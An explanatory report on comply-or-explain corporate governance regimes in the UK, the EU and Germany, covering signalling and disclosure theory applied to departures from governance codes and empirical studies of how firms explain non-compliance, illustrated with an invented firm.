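# Comply-or-explain regimes and what non-adherence reveals about firms

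## What is a comply-or-explain regime, and what counts as not adhering?

Comply-or-explain is a form of regulation that lets a company depart from a code of good practice if it discloses the departure and gives its reasons. It is used mainly in corporate governance, the arrangements by which a board of directors runs a company and answers to its shareholders. The first such code appeared in the United Kingdom in 1992. Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009), in *Applying ‘Comply-or-Explain’*, report that more than fifty countries have since imitated it. Most national codes work by comply-or-explain, and European Union law requires listed companies, those whose shares trade on a regulated stock market, to report on the same basis.

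When a company does not follow a provision (a specific recommendation in a code), outsiders have to work out why. The company may have found a better way to control the same risk, or it may just be good at writing explanations for regulators. It may also be small, family-controlled or new to the stock market, so that the provision suits it poorly even if its standards are high. Outsiders face a similar problem when companies that build the most capable AI models sign, refuse or revise voluntary codes.

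"Not adhering" can mean departing from a provision, which the regime permits. It can also mean concealing the departure or leaving out the reasons for it, which breaks the regime itself.

### The Cadbury Committee's problem

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury to examine the financial side of corporate governance. Investors had lost confidence in company accounts. Cambridge Judge Business School, on its page *Access the report*, says the committee was prompted by the sudden collapses of the wallpaper group Coloroll and Asil Nadir's Polly Peck, whose apparently healthy accounts had given no warning. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's companies kept the subject in the news while the committee worked. The committee concluded in its *Report of the Committee on the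 Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) that accounting standards were loose, that no clear framework ensured that directors kept their financial controls under review, and that competition made it hard for auditors to stand up to demanding boards.

The committee wrote a Code of Best Practice for every listed company registered in the UK. It argued against making the code law because a statute would set a minimum standard, and boards would be more likely to obey its letter than its spirit. It argued that a voluntary code coupled with disclosure would let shareholders press companies towards best practice while leaving some room in how each company got there. The committee added that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code.

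The same code also had to suit very different companies. The committee's recommendations on board committees meant that every board needed at least three non-executive directors (members who do not manage the company), two of them independent of it. A large bank could meet this at little expense, but a small manufacturer with four directors, all of them managers, would have to nearly double its board. The committee accepted that some smaller companies could not yet comply and let them give their reasons instead, though it still wanted them to aim for full compliance.

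Companies differ in ownership as well as size. Many governance provisions protect scattered shareholders, who each have too little at stake to watch the managers closely. A family that holds 60 per cent of the shares can watch the managers itself and can dismiss the chair. The danger in such a company is that the family will favour itself over the other shareholders, which a limit on the chair's term does little to prevent. Under comply-or-explain, the code's drafters need not foresee all these differences and write exceptions for them. As Seidl and colleagues point out, each company works out for itself where a provision does not fit, and the code stays short.

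### How the parts fit together

The current British code, the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), has five sections, running from board leadership to pay. Each contains lettered principles, which set broad aims, and numbered provisions, which make specific recommendations. Under Principle K, for instance, a board should consider how long its members have served and refresh its membership regularly. Provision 19 sets a time limit for part of that aim, recommending that the chair not stay in post beyond nine years from first joining the board.

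The flexibility covers only the provisions, not the principles. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the UK's financial markets and now writes the listing rules, sets out the annual disclosure requirements in *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024). A company must state how it has applied the principles, in a way that lets shareholders evaluate what it did. It must also state whether it complied with all the relevant provisions throughout the accounting period. If it did not, it must give the provisions concerned, the period of non-compliance for any continuing provision, and its reasons.

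The word "throughout" makes the test stricter than it looks, because even a temporary lapse counts. Under Provision 11, at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent non-executives. If one of them resigns without notice and the board falls below half for two months, the company has departed from the provision and must report it, even though nobody chose this. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) gives a sudden resignation like this as its example of an unavoidable departure. A count of departures therefore includes both deliberate and accidental ones.

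Companies must therefore make the statement, but they need not follow the provisions. For example, a company can keep its chair for twelve years without breaking a rule. The Cadbury Committee expected the Stock Exchange to enforce the duty to make the statement like any other listing obligation, if necessary by publishing a formal censure.

Shareholders judge a company's reasons for departing from the code; the body that issues the code does not approve or reject them. Shareholders can question the board, vote against its directors or sell their shares. In the theory that Seidl and colleagues set out, the market evaluates departures and punishes unjustified ones through a lower share price. The code names some grounds that shareholders might accept, including a company's size, complexity, history and ownership structure, and the FRC asks investors not to judge explanations mechanically. Nothing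 in the design guarantees that shareholders will assess explanations and act on them, so how far they do is an empirical question.

Auditors review only part of a company's statement. The Cadbury Committee wanted them to review only the parts they could verify objectively. Under the current FCA rule, they review what a company reports on Provision 6, about how staff can raise concerns, and on Provisions 24 to 29, about audit, risk and internal control. Nobody outside the company has to check its statement on the chair's length of service before publication.

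### The European Union's version

Codes spread through Europe country by country before the EU legislated. Haar's *Shareholder Wealth vs. Stakeholder interests* lists the French, Swedish, Austrian and Swiss codes among those that followed Cadbury's. It notes that countries adopted comply-or-explain despite considerable differences in share ownership and legal tradition.

EU law then made the statement compulsory without imposing a common code. The European Union's *Directive 2006/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) requires a company with securities on a regulated market to include a corporate governance statement in its annual report. In it, the company must name the code it is subject to or has chosen, and explain which parts it departs from and why. A company that decides to apply none of the code's provisions must give its reasons, and by doing so can satisfy the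 directive if national law allows that choice. Member states had until 5 September 2008 to bring the directive into national law. Britain had little to change, and according to the UK Government (2009), the financial regulator at the time made the necessary rules in June 2008. Under the FCA's *DTR 7.2 Corporate governance statements*, a company that meets the listing rule on comply-or-explain also meets the European requirement to report departures.

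The duty is now in Article 20 of the Accounting Directive, the European Union's *Directive 2013/34/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). Auditors must give an opinion on some of the governance statement, such as its description of internal controls over financial reporting. For departures from the code, they check only that the company has provided the information, so even a worthless explanation passes.

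The European Commission took up that weakness in a recommendation, an instrument that binds nobody. The European Commission's *On the quality of corporate governance reporting* (2014) asks a company to do the following for each departure:

- explain in what manner it has departed from the provision;
- describe its reasons;
- describe how it took the decision internally;
- if the departure is temporary, give the date by which it expects to comply;
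- where it has put something else in place, describe the measure and explain how it serves the provision's purpose.

The FRC's otherwise similar checklist has no direct counterpart to the request for an account of the internal decision. The request is useful because the answer may show readers whether the board weighed the matter beforehand or noticed it while drafting the annual report.

The Commission also accepted that a departure could in some cases allow a company to govern itself more effectively, whereas the Cadbury committee had in 1992 treated non-compliance by small companies as a stage to grow out of. The FRC went further in 2026 and called an explanation "evidence of better governance than tick box compliance", especially where a provision does not suit the company. This is an opinion, not a finding about companies that depart from the code, and it comes from the body that maintains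 the code and wants companies to use its flexibility.

### Germany: disclosure first, reasons later

Lawmakers can choose whether companies must give reasons for departing from a code, as Muelbert (2014) notes, and Germany has tried both approaches. A government commission under Gerhard Cromme adopted the German Corporate Governance Code in February 2002. That year the legislature added section 161 to the Stock Corporation Act, which put the duty in statute, whereas the British duty rested on a listing rule. The government's bill, published as the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur weiteren Reform des Aktien- und Bilanzrechts* (2002), required the management board and the supervisory board of each listed company to declare every year that the company had followed and would follow the code's recommendations, or to state which ones it did not apply. Neither the bill nor the enacted text,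 which Haar translates, required them to give reasons.

The duty came seven years later, with an accounting reform called BilMoG. KPMG's *Audit Committee Quarterly I/2009* (2009) records that the reform passed the Bundestag on 26 March 2009 and the upper house, the Bundesrat, on 3 April, after the deadline in the 2006 directive. Strictly speaking, the German rule was comply-or-disclose from 2002 until the reform.

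In 2005, the listing rules required British companies to explain their departures from the code, but German law did not yet require German companies to do so. This was still the case in 2006, when the statements that Seidl and colleagues used to compare 257 companies in the two countries were published. Differences between the countries in those years may therefore reflect the rules more than the companies.

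The German declaration also differs in the period it covers. A British company reports on the past accounting year, while German boards commit themselves for the future as well. A German declaration can therefore be true when the boards sign it and false three months later, if the company drops a recommendation it had undertaken to follow.

### Four outcomes

Tarnside Valves plc, an invented example, is listed in London and is preparing its annual report for 2025. Its chair, Helen Marsh, joined the board as a non-executive director in May 2015 and became chair in May 2020. The nine years in Provision 19 run from the day she joined the board, as the FRC confirms in the questions and answers it publishes with the code, so they ended in May 2024.

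| Outcome | Who chairs the board in 2025 | What the annual report contains | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | A successor, since May 2024 | A true statement of full compliance | Kept |
| Departs and explains | Marsh, with no end date | Provision 19 named, with reasons | Kept |
| Departs without explaining | Marsh, with no end date | Provision 19 named, no reasons | Broken |
| Claims compliance while departing | Marsh, with no end date | A false statement of full compliance | Broken |

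Tarnside's board is the same in three of the four rows. Those rows differ only in a few lines of the annual report, which determine whether Tarnside has broken a rule.

The outcomes in the table can be hard to tell apart. Provision 19 allows a board to extend the nine years for a limited time, with a clear explanation, particularly where the chair was already a non-executive director on appointment, as Marsh was. Board Agenda (2018) reported that this flexibility came after an earlier draft had appeared to impose a flat limit. That draft alarmed companies with long-serving chairs, 19 of them in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. If Tarnside had kept Marsh until May 2026 to finish recruiting her successor, and had explained this clearly, it could fairly have reported compliance, though a more cautious company secretary might have reported a departure. The provision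 doesn't say how many months a "limited time" is, so the number of reported departures depends partly on how companies choose to classify themselves.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as explaining. Suppose Tarnside writes that Marsh is leading the transfer of the company's pension scheme to an insurer, that the transfer should close in March 2027, that the senior independent director reviews her performance every year, and that the search for a successor will begin once the transfer is done. That explanation is specific, because it gives facts about Tarnside that a shareholder could check or ask about. Suppose instead it writes that the board continues to value the chair's skills and experience. That is boilerplate, because any company could print it about any chair, and the FRC quotes some very similar sentences from real annual reports as examples of vagueness. The listing rule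 requires reasons but sets no standard for them, so boilerplate probably keeps Tarnside within that rule, although it falls short of Principle C of the code, under which an explanation should be clear. It is simplest to count boilerplate as a poor explanation, so that "departs without explaining" covers only companies that give no reasons at all.

A company can claim compliance falsely by mistake. Tarnside's company secretary might mistakenly count the nine years from May 2020, when Marsh became chair, and believe that she has until 2029. The FRC explains on its website when the nine years start, which suggests that companies ask. Another company might know that its chair has overstayed and hope that nobody notices. Both companies would publish the same claim of compliance. In its reviews of annual reports, the FRC has found several companies that reported full compliance but had not disclosed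 a clear departure, and it warns that such a discrepancy casts doubt on the rest of the report.

A false claim of compliance is harder for shareholders to deal with than an unexplained departure, the other way of breaking the regime. They can see the departure on the page and ask the board about it, but a statement of full compliance gives them no reason to ask. At Tarnside, they would find the error only by comparing the statement with the date in Marsh's biography.

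## What could a departure tell an outsider about a firm?

Shareholders who read in Tarnside's annual report that Helen Marsh has served more than nine years learn one fact about the board. They want to know whether anyone still holds the managers to account, but an annual report cannot prove that, so they have to infer it from what the company does and writes. Economists have two bodies of theory for this kind of inference. Signalling theory deals with acts that are more burdensome for some kinds of firm than for others, and disclosure theory deals with evidence that a firm could have produced but did not.

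### When an act separates firms

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who, before hiring applicants, can see how much education they have but not how productive they are. Workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer, and each unit of education costs them 1 in money and effort. Workers in the other group are worth 2, and each unit costs them 0.5. Education does not make either group more productive.

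Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they buy none. The more productive would spend 0.75 to gain 1, so they buy 1.5 units. The employer finds that the educated workers are worth 2 and has no reason to change the rule. Economists call this separation, meaning that different kinds of worker act differently and can be identified by what they do. Any threshold between 1 and 2 produces it in Spence's example.

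Education can signal a worker's ability only if it costs better workers less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, an outcome called pooling. Pooling can also happen when the costs differ. Suppose the two groups are equally numerous, and the employer pays 1.5, the average worth, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Both groups now buy 0.4 units, because the extra 0.5 in pay covers the cost for either. The requirement persists even though it conveys no information. Similarly, if every company under a governance code printed a paragraph about its long-serving chair because leaving it out would look bad, readers would learn nothing from the paragraph.

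Spence adds in a footnote that the cost of a signal may fall with one ability and not with another. Under comply-or-explain, a board that has real reasons can write a specific explanation more easily, but so can a company with a good lawyer. Spence also shows that a signal has to be available in suitable amounts. If workers could get only one unit of education or three, nobody could stand out, because one unit would be worth getting for everyone and three would not be worth getting even for the better workers. A company may face a similar choice between a line of boilerplate and an outside review of its board that costs more than being believed is worth.

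Spence reserves the word "signal" for attributes people can change and calls the rest "indices". A company's size, controlling family and listing date work as indices. A family could sell its shares, but it is unlikely to give up control just to improve the company's governance statement. Spence notes that a changeable attribute becomes an index in practice when changing it costs far more than the gain, and gives home ownership in the loan market as an example.

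Indices still affect how outsiders read signals, because outsiders treat each applicant as an average member of the group that shares the same indices. Spence shows that two groups with identical abilities can settle at different education thresholds, say 1.1 and 1.9, so that able people in the second group need more education to prove the same ability. Investors might likewise accept a three-sentence explanation from a very large company but want two pages from an equally careful small family firm.

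### Why silence can be bad news

Disclosure theory starts by assuming that a firm has evidence it can show or withhold. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but can be as vague as he likes. If he says there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to give the true number.

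Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of the data he holds about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman withholds nothing that matters. Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors pay 50, the average, for any company that stays silent. Every company worth more than 50 then discloses its value. The silent ones are now worth 25 on average, so those worth more than 25 disclose too, and so on down to the worst.

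Grossman's argument, unlike Spence's, does not require costs to differ between good and bad firms. Under comply-or-explain, silence usually takes the form of boilerplate. If Tarnside writes only that it values Marsh's skills and experience, a reader who follows Grossman's logic concludes that there is no pension transfer, no yearly review of her performance and no plan to replace her.

### What stops the inference

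Grossman and Milgrom assume that disclosing costs nothing, that nobody lies and that readers notice what is missing. Annual reports don't fully meet any of these conditions.

Suppose first that each company in the example must spend 30 to prove its worth. Unravelling then stops at 60. The silent companies, worth between 0 and 60, average 30, and a company worth exactly 60 gets 30 whether it stays silent or discloses. Robert Verrecchia proved in 1983 that the value above which firms disclose rises with the fixed cost of disclosure, and Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) summarises the result.

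Readers can allow for a disclosure cost they know, but this is harder when the cost differs between firms and only the firm knows its own. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models this case. A firm discloses if its value, less its own cost, is at least what investors pay for a silent firm. If the same companies follow that rule, but half disclose for free and half pay 30, investors pay about 21 for a silent company, and those with the high cost stay silent unless they are worth more than about 51. A high-cost company of average value, 50, therefore gets the same price as low-value companies that stay silent.

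In a model estimated on managers' earnings forecasts, the cost of disclosure was high on average and varied widely. These estimates do not carry over to governance codes, because an earnings forecast can help competitors much more than an account of a chair's tenure can. The cost of explaining a departure probably comes more from lawyers' time and embarrassment than from helping competitors, and there is no obvious reason why it should be equal across firms.

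The same model covers firms that have nothing to disclose, an idea Ronald Dye introduced in 1985. It treats a firm without evidence as having an infinite cost of disclosure, and outsiders cannot distinguish that firm from one that is hiding something. Ignorance is an innocent reason for silence in most markets, but less so under comply-or-explain, because a board with no reasons for a departure has presumably not thought about it, which is close to what shareholders wanted to find out.

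However, firms may disclose even when doing so is costly. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu show that all firms may disclose if very bad outcomes are common, because a silent firm risks being mistaken for one of the worst. A companion paper, *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), adds readers who take in a disclosure imperfectly. This helps a mediocre firm that discloses, because investors partly confuse it with better firms. In this model, all firms disclose when costs are small. When costs are larger, there are two possible outcomes, and in the one with more disclosure, a rise in cost increases disclosure further. So if nearly every company under a code explains its departures at length, explaining may cost little, or it may cost a lot but do less harm than silence.

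Companies can also make claims too vague for anyone to check, like the doctor in Grossman's example who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. Where quality cannot be verified, he suggests that sellers guarantee something buyers can observe later. A carmaker that cannot prove how well it builds its cars can promise to pay for breakdowns, and a maker of bad cars would lose money on the same promise. The nearest equivalent in a governance statement is a date by which the company will comply, although missing it hurts the company only if readers go back and check.

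Many outsiders are probably not sceptical enough when a firm withholds its reasons for a departure. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which some players, the senders, had private information that they could reveal to other players, the receivers, or withhold. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback, and senders on average predicted accurately how receivers would act. Shareholders probably get less feedback than the players did, since a badly governed company can go years without visible trouble.

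Even sceptical readers have limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of a salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer rightly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those he heard. An investor who skims several hundred annual reports may not allow for this selection.

### Four firms and one explanation

In an invented example that combines these forces, four companies depart from the same provision. Two are careful, meaning they control the risk behind the provision by some other means, and two are careless. One company of each kind has good counsel, that is, lawyers and a company secretary who know the code well. Each of the four can write a specific explanation or print boilerplate, which costs nothing. Readers who see a specific explanation believe the company is careful, and being believed is worth 10 to the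 company.

A specific explanation costs 2 for the careful company with counsel and 6 for the careless one with counsel, which has to invent consistent reasons. The careful company without counsel has to find out what the code requires and pay for outside advice, so its cost is 12. The careless company without counsel has a cost of 18. Each company explains if its cost is below 10.

| Company | Explanation only | With random checks | With checks and a template |
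|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with counsel | 2, explains | 2, explains | 2, explains |
| Careless, with counsel | 6, explains | 11, boilerplate | 11, boilerplate |
| Careful, without counsel | 12, boilerplate | 12, boilerplate | 8, explains |
| Careless, without counsel | 18, boilerplate | 23, boilerplate | 19, boilerplate |

At first, both companies with counsel explain and neither of the others does. A specific explanation therefore shows that a company has counsel, but nothing about whether it is careful. Care lowers the cost of explaining, so the example meets Spence's condition, but counsel lowers it much more. Counsel saves a careful company 10 and a careless one 12, while care saves a company with counsel only 4.

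Now suppose that a regulator checks one explanation in four and fines a company 20 if its reasons are false. This adds an expected 5 to the cost of lying. Lying would now cost the careless company with counsel 11, so it goes back to boilerplate. Explaining still costs the careful company with counsel 2. Every company that explains is now careful, but boilerplate remains hard to interpret because both careless companies and the careful company without counsel use it.

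A short official template can make explanations a signal of care, even when some companies lack counsel. Suppose the form asks which provision the company departs from, what it does instead and when it expects to comply, and that it cuts the cost of explaining by 4 for companies without counsel. The careful company without counsel can now explain for 8 and does so. The careless one would have to spend 14 to fill in the form plausibly and would face an expected fine of 5, so it does not explain. Both careful companies, with and without counsel, therefore explain, and neither careless one does.

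Separation holds only while being believed is worth between 8 and 11. Above 11 the careless company with counsel lies again, and below 8 the careful company without counsel drops out. The regulator also has to check more than one explanation in five, because at one in five the expected fine is 4 and the careless company with counsel breaks even by lying. Occasional errors by the regulator matter less, because the careful company without counsel would not drop out until the regulator fined four in ten of the truthful explanations it checks.

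The template must not help every company, because if it saved the careless company with counsel more than 1, that company would start explaining again. A form that asks for facts may avoid this problem, since companies with counsel already know what to put in it, but a form that supplies ready-made sentences does not.

The checks also depend on the assumption that a careless company has to lie. Tarnside could truthfully report a pension transfer and still have nobody who stands up to its chair, and a check on the transfer would find nothing wrong. A useful check would have to cover the arrangement that supposedly replaces the provision, such as the yearly review of Marsh's performance. Neither the British listing rules nor the European directive requires auditors to examine such arrangements.

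The example also fixes the reward for an explanation at 10, which assumes that readers never learn. If the four kinds of company are equally common, then in the first column half the companies that explain are careful, and so are half of those that print boilerplate. Readers who noticed would stop rewarding explanations, and companies would have no reason to write them. The first column is therefore not an equilibrium in Spence's sense, and it can last only while readers don't notice. The other two columns can last even if readers learn. With checks alone, a third of the boilerplate companies are careful, so well-informed readers would value an explanation at about 6.7, still well above the 2 it costs the only kind of company that writes one. With the template as well, the full 10 is justified.

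### Three rival readings

Outsiders cannot directly see why a company departs from a code. They may attribute the departure to the company's care, its circumstances or its regulatory sophistication, meaning its skill and resources for meeting regulatory demands and writing about them, regardless of its underlying conduct. Each explanation leads to different expectations.

| Reading | Who departs | Who explains well | What follows |
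|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Careless firms, and careful firms that control the risk another way | Careful firms, with or without counsel | Less trouble after specific explanations than after boilerplate |
| Regulatory sophistication | Firms of all kinds, though those with counsel report fewer departures | Firms with counsel, whatever the provision | No difference in trouble among firms with equal resources |
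| Circumstance | Small, family-controlled and newly listed firms, from provisions that suit them badly | Similar firms give similar reasons, and quality varies little among them | Departures end when circumstances change, and trouble is no more common than at similar firms that comply |

"Trouble" here means the harm that the provision is meant to prevent, such as false accounts that a more independent board would have caught. Sophisticated firms are likely to report fewer departures because a skilled company secretary can often describe a chair's extra year in office as the "limited time" that the British code allows.

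The readings overlap because large companies can afford counsel and may also be more careful. Suppose that 70 of every 100 companies with counsel are careful, against 40 of every 100 without, and that companies with counsel write specific explanations while the others don't. If the two groups are the same size, an outsider who knows nothing else should put the chance that a company is careful at 55 per cent before reading its explanation, and at 70 per cent if the explanation is specific. But an outsider who already knows that the company has counsel learns nothing more from the explanation. A correlation between good explanations and good conduct would therefore not show that the explanations themselves carry information about care.

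The first step in separating the readings is to compare firms of similar size, ownership and years since listing. If departures are equally common at careful and careless firms within such a group, circumstance explains most of them. Changes within a single company also help. If a company's explanations improve after it hires a new secretary or law firm while the board stays the same, the improvement would point to sophistication. If departures stop after the founding family sells its stake, they came from circumstance.

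To test for care, someone has to look beyond the company's explanation, either by checking that the substitute arrangement exists or by following the company for several years. Fines and public censures are poor measures of conduct, because a company that handles regulators well may avoid them without behaving any better. Corrections to past accounts are more useful, although someone has to discover the error first. Any study that relies on companies to report their own departures will also miss companies that falsely claim full compliance.

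How companies respond when a regulator starts checking their explanations would be especially informative. In the example, the careless company with counsel looks exactly like its careful counterpart until checks begin, when it abandons its specific explanation. If many companies switched to boilerplate after checks began, a researcher would have good grounds to suspect that their earlier explanations were false, though some honest companies might also switch out of caution.

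Tarnside's shareholders can run a small version of this test. If the pension transfer closes in March 2027 and the search for a new chair then begins, as promised, the explanation was at least true. If the next annual report instead gives a new and equally specific reason for keeping Marsh, that suggests the detail in the explanations reflects how the reports are drafted more than what the board intends.

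## How often do firms depart from the codes, and what reasons do they give?

Explanations as specific as Tarnside's account of its pension transfer are uncommon in real annual reports. Researchers have counted departures from the British code in reports going back to 1998 and sorted the reasons companies gave. Large companies follow most provisions. Many of those that depart give a reason that could apply to any company, and some give none.

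### Eight provisions, 1998 to 2004

The Combined Code, which succeeded the Cadbury Committee's code, applied from the end of 1998 until October 2004. For *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005) studied the 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350 (the index of the 350 largest companies listed in London) at the end of 2003, reading their annual reports for the years up to June 2004. They left out financial companies, whose governance also depends on separate regulation.

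They recorded whether each company followed eight provisions each year. Under these provisions, a company should have different people as chair and chief executive, and should name a senior non-executive director, other than the chair, to whom people could take concerns. Non-executives should make up at least a third of the board, and most of them should be independent. Executives should have notice periods of a year or less. The other provisions covered the nomination, pay and audit committees.

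Some reports were missing, which left 10,288 cases in which a company could follow or depart from a provision. Companies followed the provision in 8,712 of them, or 84.7 per cent. The rate rose from 76.7 per cent at the start to 91.4 per cent at the end. Even so, 44 per cent of companies departed from at least one of the eight provisions in 2004, down from more than 90 per cent in 1998. If departures had been spread randomly across companies, the 2004 figure would have been at least 51 per cent, so they were somewhat concentrated in the same companies.

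About two-thirds of the rise came from two provisions. Compliance rose from 35 to 80 per cent on notice periods and from 57 to 92 per cent on the senior independent director. The Cadbury code had allowed three-year contracts and had no provision on a senior independent director, so companies were adjusting to new requirements. A high departure rate may show only that a provision is recent. The sample may also exaggerate the trend, since it omits companies that collapsed or left the index before the end of 2003.

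### Specific and general reasons

Arcot and colleagues sorted the departures by whether the company gave no reason, a general reason or a specific one. Companies gave no reason for about 17 per cent of departures, a share that fell slightly only towards the end of the period. A reason counted as specific if it included facts about the company's own circumstances that a reader could verify, and as general if it did not.

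Companies give both specific and general reasons for not naming a senior independent director. In 1998 the industrial group BBA wrote that three new non-executives had joined within the past twelve months and that the board needed time to settle before filling the role. This reason is specific because anyone could check the three appointments. In 1999 the news agency Reuters gave a general reason, writing that it considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present". Readers could learn from this only that the board had made up its mind.

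A specific reason is not always a good one. In 2002 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline defended 24-month notice periods for its executives by saying that shorter ones would make its pay less competitive globally and weaken its protection of intellectual property. A shareholder could check that the contracts contained non-competition and confidentiality clauses, but not whether those clauses needed 24 months' notice to work. Long notice also makes an executive expensive to dismiss. Arcot and colleagues did not judge whether reasons made business sense, so they call their own classification optimistic. In a related paper, two of them checked whether the explanations were true where they could, and found some that were inaccurate.

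In one rough summary, firms comply in about ninety of every hundred cases. Of the ten departures, they give no reason for two, a general reason for six and a specific reason for two.

Companies gave specific reasons for more than 40 per cent of departures from the provision on the senior independent director, against 14 per cent for the nomination committee. Their reasons for having no senior independent director varied, and included the risk of dividing the board. Many companies that departed from the pay committee provision just asserted that following it would not be in the company's interest.

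Companies complied most with the two provisions on the number and independence of non-executives, at 98 and 95 per cent by 2004, but gave no explanation for more than a quarter of their departures from them. Arcot and colleagues suggested making both provisions compulsory, because the few companies that departed from them seldom justified doing so. The argument assumes that a company that gives no reason has none. Arcot and colleagues conceded that some companies may have had good reasons that they did not write down, though they found that puzzling.

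They also followed each company over time. Most companies that departed from the code gave the same kind of explanation until they fully complied, rather than first replacing a general reason with a specific one. The share of specific reasons rose after 2001 mainly because companies with poor explanations moved to compliance faster than the others.

A company can have good reason to repeat an explanation. If its founding family owns 60 per cent of the shares, its reason will stay the same until the family sells. But that reason is easy to state in a checkable way, and most of the repeated explanations were general. Companies that stopped complying with a provision explained even less. Most gave no reason, and in the whole sample Arcot and colleagues found only one that gave a specific reason other than a temporary one, such as a sudden vacancy. If companies were using the code's flexibility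 to adapt as their circumstances changed, there should have been many more such cases. Arcot and colleagues suspected that companies had little incentive to write better explanations because shareholders seemed to press for compliance and ignore the reasons given.

### Britain and Germany compared

Sorting reasons into specific and general leaves out what kind of argument a company makes. Seidl and colleagues classified the arguments in the 2006 statements of 129 British and 128 German companies, which contained 708 departures, about four in five of them German. Two of the researchers independently sorted fifty passages and compared their categories, did the same with another hundred, and then classified the rest. They ended with about twenty categories in a few broad groups.

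| What the company wrote | UK, % of explanations | Germany, % of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The departure only, with no reason | 15 | 39 |
| What it does instead, with no reason | 17 | 8 |
| An empty reason | 9 | 9 |
| An objection to the provision itself | 7 | 19 |
| A reason from its own situation | 52 | 22 |
| Other or unclear | 1 | 3 |

The photo company CeWe Color wrote, in effect, that it departed from a recommendation because it wished to continue as before. Seidl and colleagues counted empty reasons like this one together with missing ones, and concluded that companies did not properly justify almost a quarter of the British departures and almost half of the German ones.

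Situational reasons were the kind the Cadbury Committee had in mind, and many of those given in Britain were temporary. The fashion company Burberry had recently separated from its parent, GUS. Other boards had lost a director through ill health, and some companies were new to the London market. These departures reflect the timing of events more than how a company prefers to govern itself. Hardly any company in either country cited its industry as a reason, although one of the architects of the German code had expected companies to do so.

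Some companies object to the provision itself rather than claiming that their own case is special. The health-care company Fresenius, for example, argued that publishing each executive's pay would make it harder to vary pay by performance. More than half of the German companies departed from the recommendation to publish it. About 43 per cent, some of them the same companies, departed from the recommendation that directors bear part of the cost of claims under the liability insurance that the company buys for them. A number of these objected on principle, and Seidl and colleagues note that directors had an obvious personal interest in that objection.

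Objections of this kind can still be right. Many British companies refused to follow a rule that kept the chair off the pay committee, and the code's drafters eventually agreed with them and changed the rule. A company with its chair on that committee could then comply without changing anything. Outsiders could have learned about a defect in the code from such a company's earlier departure, but very little about the company itself.

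Britain and Germany differed as much in the number of departures as in the reasons. In Britain 52 per cent of companies reported full compliance, against 14 per cent in Germany. The German code was longer, with 82 recommendations to the British 48, but that does not fully explain the gap, because German companies also departed from a larger share of the provisions, about 5 per cent on average against 2 per cent in Britain. A few companies account for a good part of the German total. Depfa Bank reported 30 departures, and the consumer-goods company Henkel reported 20, most of which resulted from its unusual legal form.

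The lack of a legal duty to give reasons cannot fully explain why many German companies gave none, because the German code itself recommended explaining departures in the annual report. The code was also only four years old, and compliance with it was still rising. The German sample included companies worth as little as €50 million, while the smallest British company was worth about €3 billion, and in both countries full compliance was rarer among smaller companies. Seidl and colleagues add that many German companies had a dominant shareholder, who may have seen little need for a public justification. Their data cannot separate these causes, so the gap between the two countries is poor evidence that German boards were less careful.

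### Seven qualities of an explanation

Researchers can also grade explanations on how easy they are to find and understand. Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, set out seven qualities drawn from accounting standards and earlier research on disclosure. They applied them to the FTSE 350 companies that reported departures in 2004/5 (204 companies) and in 2011/12 (125 companies).

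| Quality | What they looked at | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Companies explaining at the start of the governance report | 54% | 63% |
| Comprehensiveness | Companies naming the provision by number alongside a tailored explanation | under 40% | about 60% |
| Originality | Copying, tested on 32 explanations for one person being both chair and chief executive | Little sign of copying | Little sign of copying |
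| Length | Average number of words | 74 | 87 |
| Complexity | Readability scores | Nearly all difficult | Nearly all difficult |
| Specificity | Share without a specific explanation | 55% | 60% |
| Attestation | Auditors raising a concern | None | None |

Shrives and Brennan tested for copying by running the 32 explanations through Turnitin, a plagiarism checker. Twelve partly matched other companies' explanations, but the shared words came from the code. Over a third matched student essays, apparently because the students had quoted the companies. These results do not rule out boilerplate, since companies can give equally uninformative explanations in different words.

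Among FTSE 250 companies, the 250 that rank below the FTSE 100 in size, the average explanation grew from 71 to 83 words while the share of specific explanations fell. Shrives and Brennan had treated length as a rough sign of effort, and explanations of fewer than 30 words, about one in eight in 2011/12, are indeed unlikely to include both the facts and the reasons. Above 30 words, a longer explanation is often no better than a shorter one.

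The measure of complexity included the passive voice, because a company that writes "the Code has not been complied with" doesn't say who decided this. FTSE 100 companies cut their use of the passive from 31 to 19 per cent, but its use did not fall in the FTSE 250. A few companies that had corrected a departure by the end of the year gave no reason for it, although the code covers the whole year.

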